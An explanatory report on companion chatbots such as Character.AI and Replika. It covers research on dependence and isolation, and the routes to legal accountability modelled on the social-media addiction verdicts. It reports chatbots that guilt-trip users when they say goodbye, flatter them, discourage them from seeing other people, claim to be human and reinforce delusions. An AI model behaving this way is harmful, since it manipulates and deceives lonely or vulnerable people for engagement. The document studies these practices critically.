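# Legal accountability for companion chatbots that foster dependence in vulnerable users

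## What are companion chatbots, and how can the law hold their makers to account?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that keeps up a personal, human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, as a friend, partner or confidant might. Two of the best-known are Character.AI, where users create characters or chat with fictional figures and celebrities, and Replika, which offers each user a customizable companion. Operators, the companies that make these products available to the public, now face lawsuits from families, action by state attorneys general, fines from regulators and the first laws aimed specifically at companion chatbots. Much of this legal activity began with deaths and self-harm among teenagers. It is harder to say what the law can do when nobody has died and the complaint is that a company built something a lonely or unwell person cannot stop using.

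### Companions by design and by use

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as assistants for many tasks, but some people also use them for company. These people probably outnumber the users of dedicated companion apps. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 83% of the American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while only 8% had used Character.AI. These figures count use of any kind, so they do not show exactly where the personal conversations took place, but it is unlikely that most of them were on Character.AI.

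Any legal rule therefore has to settle whether a companion is something a company designs or something a user makes of a product. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion by its use, as any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. California's SB 243, a 2025 statute, defines it by what the system can do. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the statute covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, have anthropomorphic features and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes customer service bots, stand-alone voice assistants, and video game characters that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit content. New York's definition is slightly narrower because it also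 refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or send unsolicited prompts. ChatGPT can do most of what the California text describes, and the Forum expects uncertainty about general-purpose products to continue.

### How many people use them

Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots vary several-fold, mostly because surveys measure different things. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and that 52% did so a few times a month or more. Respondents could count ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion. For the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 13- to 17-year-olds what they used chatbots for. Of all teenagers, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.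 The last two figures are closer to companionship in the ordinary sense, so it is safer to treat 72% as a ceiling.

Gallup found similar results elsewhere. In its survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). Most of these users gave the relationship a middling rating.

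In the Elon survey, the figure for adults was 27% of American internet users, but this includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement, by far the most common purpose. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, then questioned 1,000 of these users. A fifth had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adults online. The romantic share may be much larger among young adults. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* summarizes a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, which found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a romantic AI companion.

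Character.AI had 20 million monthly users when The Decoder published *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media notes that the company banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to teenagers' suicides. In October 2026, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy to seek a buyer under court supervision. The platform was still running then, but the company said it would shut it down if no workable bid came.

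### Features that may foster dependence

Critics attribute dependence to a fairly stable list of design features, but these are not proven causes. Knox and colleagues give the fullest account of how such features might lead to harm, and they present the links as hypotheses for others to test.

A chatbot's persona is the name, character and manner that the operator or the user gives it. In the Elon survey, 19% of users had named their chatbot and 28% had told it how to treat them. A persona can make it less clear to users that they are talking to a machine. In *The Ticker Tape* (2026), Andelka Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, asked characters on Character.AI whether they were human, and one playing Oscar Wilde answered, "I am quite human, I assure you."

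Memory lets one conversation continue from the last. The operator stores details from earlier chats and feeds them back to the model, which gives the user the impression of being known. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called "Day" that kept profiles of its users and followed conversational strategies they did not know about. Over a month, 22 adults talked to it for about 75 hours. Persistent follow-up questions about feelings made some of them feel "pushed". When the researchers revealed the profiles and strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt they had been on puppet strings. The study is small and concerns control of a conversation rather than dependence, but it shows how much an operator can steer users without their knowledge.

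Chatbots can also be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In the Elon survey, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. Training is a likely cause, because developers who adjust a model according to users' ratings reward what users like to hear, which is often agreement. Developers can also train for engagement, meaning how long or how often people talk to the chatbot. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, whose makers did so explicitly. A separate cause they list is design that puts what users want in the moment ahead of what they want for themselves in the long run, like giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

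A chatbot is also available at any hour and never tires of the user. Human relationships end or fade as people move away or die, but an AI companion, as Knox and colleagues point out, has no such natural endpoint. Users of Replika have described guilt at "abandoning" a companion, and some chatbots have reportedly responded by describing themselves as hurt or afraid. Messages that invite the user back also encourage continued use, which is presumably why New York's definition refers to unsolicited prompts. In the Elon survey, 27% said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% said it discourages them from talking with other people.

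Some operators charge for more intimate features. According to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, a piece of investor research, Replika's subscription unlocks voice calls, role-play and relationship modes. Character.AI offers its core chat for free and charges $9.99 a month mainly for speed and early access. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), an analysis by a German digital rights group, argues that providers earn more when users form closer emotional bonds. This account of the incentive is plausible, but an incentive to foster dependence doesn't prove that any given company set out to do so.

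Much of what users value comes from the same features. In the Elon survey, 59% said AI gives them the support they need, and 38% said they sometimes chat with it just to feel less alone. Anyone who wants a legal ban on persistent memory or round-the-clock availability has to consider these users too.

### Four outcomes that need separating

In public debate, people conflate heavy use, emotional dependence, isolation and acute harm. These can occur in the same person, but each can also occur without the others.

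*Heavy use* means spending a lot of time with a chatbot. Character.AI's chief executive put average use at 80 minutes a day, which The Decoder compares with 95 for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. A long session may be no more harmful than an absorbing game.

*Emotional dependence* is reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to control and that crowds out other relationships or activities. Surveys measure only parts of this. In the Elon survey, 24% of adults would miss their personal conversations with AI a lot and 36% would not miss them at all. Among 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI, 20% would find a month without it hard, as would 42% of daily users, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). But that question covered every kind of AI use, including homework help. People can also miss something without being unable to stop using it. Researchers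 have only begun to test whether chatbots cause dependence in the full sense.

*Isolation* is withdrawal from other people. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 80% of teenagers who use AI companions spend more time with real friends, which is somewhat reassuring. However, in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who use AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use it less than monthly or never. Common Sense Media and Gallup both caution that they cannot tell from their data whether loneliness or AI use came first, or whether something else explains both. For one person in the Elon survey, isolation clearly came first. They wrote, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions," and described relying on AI for social needs.

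*Acute harm* means suicide, self-harm or delusion. A delusion is a fixed false belief, which a chatbot may echo and strengthen. Several families have alleged that their teenage children killed or injured themselves after using Character.AI, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In the Elon survey, 15% said their chatbot at times makes them feel less in touch with reality, which is much milder than delusion.

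The distinction between time spent, dependence, isolation and death matters because the law treats them differently. Every legal system recognizes a death as an injury, time spent is not one, and dependence and isolation fall somewhere between. A plaintiff who proves that an app was built to maximize use has not yet proved that anyone came to depend on it.

### Vulnerable users, including adults

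A vulnerable user is a person at higher risk of harm from the product because of age, mental illness, disability, grief or isolation. Children are the most obvious example, and lawmakers have concentrated on them. California's SB 243 requires operators to remind users every three hours to take a break only if they know those users are minors.

But only one item in that list is about age. In the Elon survey, companion use in its broad sense was most common among people aged 30 to 49, at 38%. Some respondents wrote that they tell their chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and one described bipolar disorder and severe anxiety. An age check does not detect these problems. Operators might detect them by scanning chat logs, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that scanning for signs of crisis may lead companies to retain sensitive mental health information. Protecting adults is also harder because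 the law generally lets them make choices that are bad for them. A rule that protects a grieving widower from his chatbot also limits what other adults may choose, and its defenders have to explain why his choice was not fully free.

### Routes to accountability

Private lawsuits over chatbots draw on several legal ideas. *Strict product liability* makes a company pay for injuries its defective product caused, without proof that the company was careless. *Negligence* requires proof that the company owed someone reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused harm. A *design defect* is a danger that is present in every copy of a product and that a reasonable design would have avoided. *Failure to warn* makes a company liable for not telling users about a risk it knew or should have known about.

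*Section 230* is the US law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. Congress passed it in 1996 with websites and message boards in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers text that a company's own model generates. A *private right of action* is a provision in a statute that lets injured people sue over a breach themselves. Without one, usually only public officials can enforce the statute.

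| Route | Who acts | What they must show | What a court or agency can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuit | The injured user or the family | A defect, carelessness or a missing warning that caused an injury the law recognizes | Damages; less often, changes to the product |
| State enforcement | A state attorney general | An unfair or deceptive business practice, usually without proof of harm to a particular user | Penalties, refunds, an end to the practice |
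| Dedicated statute | An injured user, a public official or both, depending on the statute | Breach of a listed duty, such as disclosure or a suicide-prevention protocol; a user who sues must also show injury | Under California's SB 243, damages of at least $1,000, an injunction and attorney's fees |
| Regulator | A privacy, consumer or online safety agency | Breach of the rules the agency enforces | Fines and orders to change or stop a practice |

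Character.AI has already faced most of these kinds of legal action. Families have brought private suits, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida mother sued over her son's death. The complaints in such suits contain allegations. A settlement ends a case without deciding whether the allegations are true, a verdict is a jury's finding after trial, and a judge's early ruling may establish only that a claim can go forward.

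Public authorities have instead focused on the company's handling of personal data, which they can police without proving that any user became dependent. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general intervened over the sale of its users' chats, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. They cited 2.1 million US accounts whose holders had declared themselves under 18, and wanted any buyer to honor users' opt-outs. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €158,000 for data protection violations, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

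## How strong is the evidence that chatbots cause dependence or isolation?

Surveys do not establish whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. Legal causation has two parts. *General causation* is whether a product can cause a kind of harm, and *specific causation* is whether it caused this person's harm. Studies of groups are mainly evidence about general causation. The best of them are randomized trials, in which researchers assign people to different products by chance, so that later differences between the groups probably come from the products. Several such trials of chatbots now exist, and they support the claim that some designs make people more attached to a chatbot within weeks, which is a narrower claim than much of the public debate assumes. The evidence that chatbots isolate people is weaker, and most of it comes from studies in which people chose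 how much to use them.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team came from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three ways of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some people chose their own topics, some received a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received impersonal prompts on subjects such as history or technology. They measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. The dependence scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

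The version of the chatbot people were randomly assigned made little difference to their dependence, though accounts of the result conflict. In the March 2025 text, people who used the expressive voice ended up slightly less dependent than those who typed (a coefficient of −0.11), as did people who received personal prompts compared with those who chose their own topics (−0.06). But these comparisons adjust for how long each person used the chatbot, which the assigned version affected. People talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed for 4.4. Adjusting for something the treatment changed means the comparison is no longer between the randomly assigned groups. In another abstract of the same trial, Fang and colleagues state that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions." Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) read the trial the same way in *A scoping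 review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, and this seems the safer reading.

The finding people usually quote from this trial is a correlation. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and scored higher on problematic use and dependence. The association was strongest for dependence (a coefficient of 0.10, against 0.03 for loneliness). But participants chose the extra time themselves, so someone having a bad month might have talked to the chatbot more and also felt lonelier, without either causing the other.

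Participants also used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, far below the 80 that Character.AI's chief executive has given as typical. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot establish whether using it makes people lonelier than not using it. Average loneliness fell a little over the month, which Fang and colleagues say could reflect holidays or the season.

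*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the randomized trial, argues that people mostly drift into emotional support from AI while doing something else. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague involved, get a warm reply and later come back for more support. The argument rests partly on whether the 981 participants said, before and after the trial, that they would rather talk about personal issues with a human or with an AI. Among those assigned personal prompts, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned impersonal prompts.

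Participants were randomly assigned their prompts, so earlier loneliness is unlikely to explain this contrast. But they only stated a preference, and the researchers did not check whether they confided less in their friends. Oddly, in the March text, the group whose preferences shifted most had the lower dependence scores. Perhaps people can decide that a chatbot is a decent listener without depending on it.

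### A trial that varied the warmth of the chatbot

The most informative experiment so far varied a chatbot's warmth, the feature that critics blame. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The coldest version was formal and distant. The warmest joked, claimed to have emotions and life experiences, and showed an interest in its relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

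The warm versions made people more attached. On 100-point scales, people who used them reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who used the cold versions, and almost 3 points more reliance. They were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, an effect that a single conversation did not produce. Meanwhile, the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session.

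Psychologists associate wanting something more while liking it less with addiction. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in each participant and found it in 23%. They estimate that one additional person will show it for every 23 who use a warm version of a chatbot rather than a cold one. When people also used the warm version for emotional conversations, the estimate was one additional person for every 11.

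This is the closest anyone has come to experimental proof that a design choice fosters dependence, but the measure is loose. "Wanting" here means sadness at the end of a conversation, which falls short of full emotional dependence. The reported odds imply that roughly 25% of the people with warm versions showed the pattern, against 21% of those with cold ones, so most cases had nothing to do with warmth.

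The warm versions also had no detectable effect on health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection into two scores, and the groups differed on these by 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations. With 2,000 participants, the trial could have detected quite a small average effect. People who discussed their emotions ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics, but comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that this was because the politics group improved, not because the emotional group got worse.

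### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular commercial companion apps by having a language model play the user in 1,200 short chats. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the reply. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. Most often the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it implied that the user's absence would hurt it or described physically holding the user back.

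To test whether these replies keep users from leaving, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. After the neutral goodbye, people on average stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. All five manipulative messages kept them longer. The most effective one hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say, and people who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The researchers describe the effect as an increase of up to 14 times, though in time it amounts to only 82 extra seconds. The effect was explained by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave.

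This is good evidence for a consumer protection case because it documents a widespread practice, measures its effect and shows no sign that users enjoyed it. It is much weaker evidence of dependence. The participants were new to the chatbot, and keeping someone for another minute does not mean that they will be unable to stop next week. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app altogether. Many users also leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% contained a farewell, although the share was higher in long ones. The audit also does not establish intent. A company may have designed these replies, or its model may have learned them from human dialogue in its training data.

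### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots can also reduce loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to an AI companion. Loneliness fell about as much as after a conversation with another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos. In a separate experiment, the companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to feeling heard.

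*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with a less encouraging result. For two weeks, first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the study had 296 students, and only those who texted a person became less lonely, while chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

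The two results are compatible if the relief is real but brief. Li told 404 Media that people feel better right after talking to an AI, which is when a before-and-after comparison would detect the benefit. Sam did no measurable harm. The students who talked to it missed a benefit they could have had from a stranger, which would be hard to sue over.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, came closer to testing isolation because they used a commercial companion and included a group without AI. They assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, though those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, for better or worse. The researchers checked four weeks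 later whether people had kept up the habit, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. A trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and ten minutes a day is light use, but the follow-up result is still evidence against the claim that companion chatbots are inherently addictive.

### Following users for a year

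Short trials cannot show what happens to people who talk to a companion chatbot for months, so researchers have also followed existing users. These studies cover more realistic use but do not assign participants at random.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. These associations are weak. The link between intensity and in-person contact was −0.17, where zero means no relationship, and the estimated indirect association between chatbot use and well-being, through reduced contact, was −0.02. Intensive use at the start had no direct association with well-being a year later.

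Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. However, they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use that was supposed to have reduced it. The figures would look the same if people had lost touch with their friends first and then turned to Character.AI. In addition, 63% of the original participants dropped out, and the most intensive users were the most likely to leave. The team corrected for this statistically, but such corrections cannot show what happened to the people who left. About a quarter of the remaining participants (108 of 439) had managed to stop using chatbots by the second survey.

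In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to test whether social use of chatbots predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts chatbot use. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the researchers found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. They conclude that lonely people may turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from exploratory analyses, as quoted in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Folk also told 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could drive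 both trends.

### Telling reliance from overreliance

The evidence is hard to assess partly because researchers disagree about what counts as dependence. Many questionnaires take their items from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and Diel and colleagues consider them insufficiently validated. One survey they cite classed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent, but that figure probably reflects the questionnaire's design more than the users' actual dependence.

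Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, suggest defining overreliance by how people use a chatbot rather than how much. In their definition, relying on a chatbot for comfort becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, excludes other people or erodes the user's own judgment. They applied this definition to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. At least one behavior associated with overreliance occurred in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 12 of the conversations (10.5%). The behaviors often accompanied harm but did not reliably lead to it.

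The donors volunteered, so these percentages do not describe users in general. Among users whose data carried dates, half had donated a history spanning less than a day, which makes it hard to see whether compulsion developed. The distinction between frequent use and dependence is still useful. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, which included 168 older people who used AI for company, found no clear link between frequency of use and loneliness, but a strong link between emotional dependence and loneliness. If that holds more widely, hours of use are a poor measure of the condition that plaintiffs complain of.

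### Minors and people with mental illness

The trials described above recruited adults or university students, whereas most of the lawsuits concern teenagers. The most useful study of minors may be one by Huang and colleagues, summarized by Diel and colleagues, which surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots in the second, partly because troubled teenagers wanted an escape. Dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots commonly make healthy teenagers ill, but it does not rule out that they make some ill teenagers worse.

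Smaller studies report similar results. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports that adolescents who had experienced emotional abuse were more dependent on AI, and that anxiety accounted for a small part of the link. In *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents*, personality and anxiety were also associated with dependence, but the associations were generally small. Both studies are correlational, so they cannot show whether the dependence or the factors associated with it came first.

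Teenagers' own accounts are more alarming. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorts Reddit posts about AI companions that are relevant to teenagers into 53 topics, including attachment, replacing people with chatbots and disruption of schoolwork. Another analysis, of posts about teenagers on Character.AI, found descriptions of withdrawal, relapse, lost sleep and falling grades, according to Diel and colleagues. People who post about a problem are not typical users, so these posts can't show how common the problems are. But they do describe a loss of control, which a question about sadness at the end of a chat does not measure.

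The evidence is even thinner for people with mental illness. Diel and colleagues found only seven papers on chatbots and delusions, six of them theoretical. In the seventh, researchers posed as users with increasingly delusional beliefs and found that chatbots reinforced these beliefs to varying degrees, especially when the user hinted at a delusion rather than stating it. Nobody has yet measured how such replies affect actual patients. In a survey of 283 people with mental health problems who had used companion chatbots, some reported overreliance, social withdrawal and worsening symptoms, but the survey had no comparison group.

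### What OpenAI's estimate of attachment means

In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. This figure is easy to confuse with another, because Diel and colleagues cite the same percentage for users who show signs of severe mental distress, such as suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's estimates come from its own automated classifiers, and small errors can distort estimates of something this rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would account for two-thirds of the 150,000. The classifier could also miss people who are deeply attached but never mention it. The estimate covers a single week, so it doesn't show whether the same people are attached month after month.

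Even a perfectly accurate figure would not show causation, because there is no comparison group. Some of these people may have been isolated long before they used ChatGPT, and might otherwise have become just as attached to an online game. Attributing their attachment to ChatGPT would require knowing how they would have fared without it, or with a less warm version. The figure does indicate how many users are attached. A company that produces such a count also knows it has attached users, which may matter when a court asks what risks it should have foreseen.

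### What the evidence can support

General causation is easiest to support for attachment. Kirk and colleagues showed that a relationship-seeking chatbot makes ordinary adults more attached within a month. No trial has shown that chatbots cause isolation or full dependence. Of the 36 papers on dependence that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 19 were surveys taken at a single point in time, one was an experiment, and one followed people over time. More trials would help, but researchers cannot ethically assign a lonely 14-year-old to spend four hours a day with a companion chatbot for a year. Experiments will therefore probably never reproduce the use described in the lawsuits, and courts will have to decide how far to extrapolate from milder cases.

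The evidence is stronger that some users are at higher risk. Anxious and depressed people seem more likely to become dependent, and Fang and colleagues found higher dependence among participants who had used companion apps before. These findings do not show that chatbots harm these people more. According to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a large study of Japanese adults found that the positive association between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest. So lonely users may benefit the most and also face the greatest risk. In a lawsuit, the company can cite a user's prior vulnerability as another explanation for the injury, and the plaintiff can cite it as a reason the company should have expected the injury.

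The strongest case is probably for a safer alternative design. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated warm versions of a chatbot no more helpful than cold ones, and came to like the cold ones better over the month. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot, and by their measure the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level. Giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations made little difference, so the evidence supports limits on professed feelings more than a ban on memory. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without trying to make them feel guilty. Detecting overreliance also looks feasible. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, freely available models identified 12 of 14 overreliance behaviors satisfactorily.

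Researchers have not yet tested whether any of these changes prevents dependence in people who are prone to it, and making a chatbot colder has drawbacks. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the trial, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

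## What did the lawsuits over addictive social media establish?

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms teenagers, much as they do about chatbots. Even so, in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health, and five months later Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, agreed to pay US states up to $18 billion. Lawsuits against chatbot companies borrow heavily from these cases. But most of the test cases concluded so far were settled, and settlements set no legal precedent. The Los Angeles verdict, the only one a jury has reached for an individual user, is on appeal.

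### Suing over design instead of posts

Because of Section 230, a family that sued Instagram over other people's posts about dieting would probably lose early. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, led the development of a way around this, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). He argues that the defect lies in features the company built itself. An endless feed removes natural stopping points, autoplay makes watching another video the default, notifications call people back after they leave, and recommendation algorithms choose whatever is most likely to keep them on the app. The company would have built these features whatever its users posted, so the claim does not, in theory, blame it for anyone else's speech.

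Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that this relabels editorial decisions about other people's content as design defects, and so removes Section 230's protection without repealing it. The companies also argue that the statute covers features that organize, recommend or display users' posts. They have a point, since an endless feed of dull posts would hold nobody's attention. The objection is stronger for recommendation algorithms, which determine who sees which post, than for notifications, because sending an alert to a child's phone at two in the morning is a decision about timing, regardless of what the post says.

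In April 2026, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that Section 230 does not bar the state's design claims against Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The ruling binds only Massachusetts courts, though judges elsewhere may find it persuasive.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial was Kaley, a 20-year-old identified in court papers as K.G.M. She began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and sued while still a minor. She alleged that the platforms' features made her use them compulsively, which worsened her mental health and disrupted her development. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that she also accused the companies of failing to warn users of the risks. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial,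 so only Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, faced the jury. Her case was a bellwether, a test case chosen from many similar ones to show how juries respond. Thousands more are pending before the same judge, Carolyn Kuhl.

Jurors had to decide whether the companies had knowingly engineered features such as autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and recommendations to foster addictive use among young people. They had to disregard the content of the posts and videos that Kaley saw. Her testimony suggests how hard it is to separate the effects of design from those of content. She said that cyberbullying made her feel bad but that staying away from social media made her feel worse, so she kept scrolling. Her claim was based on that pull to return, and the companies were not on trial for the bullying itself because it was content.

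Her lawyers relied heavily on internal documents, including one that described YouTube's goal of raising viewing to more than a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that his company does not design its platforms to maximize time spent, and disputed documents that suggested otherwise. Two jurors later told reporters that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he seemed to change parts of it.

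The companies mainly disputed causation. They attributed Kaley's problems to her childhood, including her father's departure when she was 3 and alleged abuse by her mother. They also pointed out that social media played only a small part in her discussions with therapists, and that nobody had diagnosed her with any addiction. Her diagnoses included anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

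On March 25, the ninth day of deliberations, the jury found both companies negligent and awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It also found that they had acted with malice, which allowed it to add $3 million in punitive damages. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google and divided the punitive damages in the same proportions, so Meta's share of the total is $4.2 million and Google's is $1.8 million. The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and harm and 9–3 on the damages, the minimum majority for a civil verdict in California.

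The jury had to find that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's illness, not that social media was the only cause or even the main one. A difficult childhood could therefore have been another cause. This test could help a chatbot user who was already depressed or isolated. But the jury compensated Kaley for diagnosed mental health problems that her compulsive use had allegedly worsened, so the verdict does not establish that anyone can recover damages for compulsive use alone. Because the verdict rests on negligence, it also leaves open whether an app is a defective product under strict liability.

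Six million dollars is trivial to companies this large, since Meta's shareholder equity was about $217 billion. But the same award in a thousand cases would cost $6 billion.

In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July and will submit their full arguments later (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, 2026). Lawyers interviewed by the Daily Journal questioned whether the design theory will survive on appeal (*Verdict against Meta, Google raises stakes in pending addiction lawsuits*, 2026). If the appeal court rejects it, many of the pending California cases could collapse regardless of their facts.

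### Later test cases

No other Los Angeles plaintiff has yet taken a case to a verdict. The next plaintiff, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment in July 2026, days before jury selection. According to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), Meta had argued that he opened his accounts only about six months before he sued and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. Jessica Nall, a technology litigator, said that such light use makes it much harder to blame a design feature. A plaintiff who barely used the app may have to argue that particular posts caused the harm, which would raise the Section 230 defense again.

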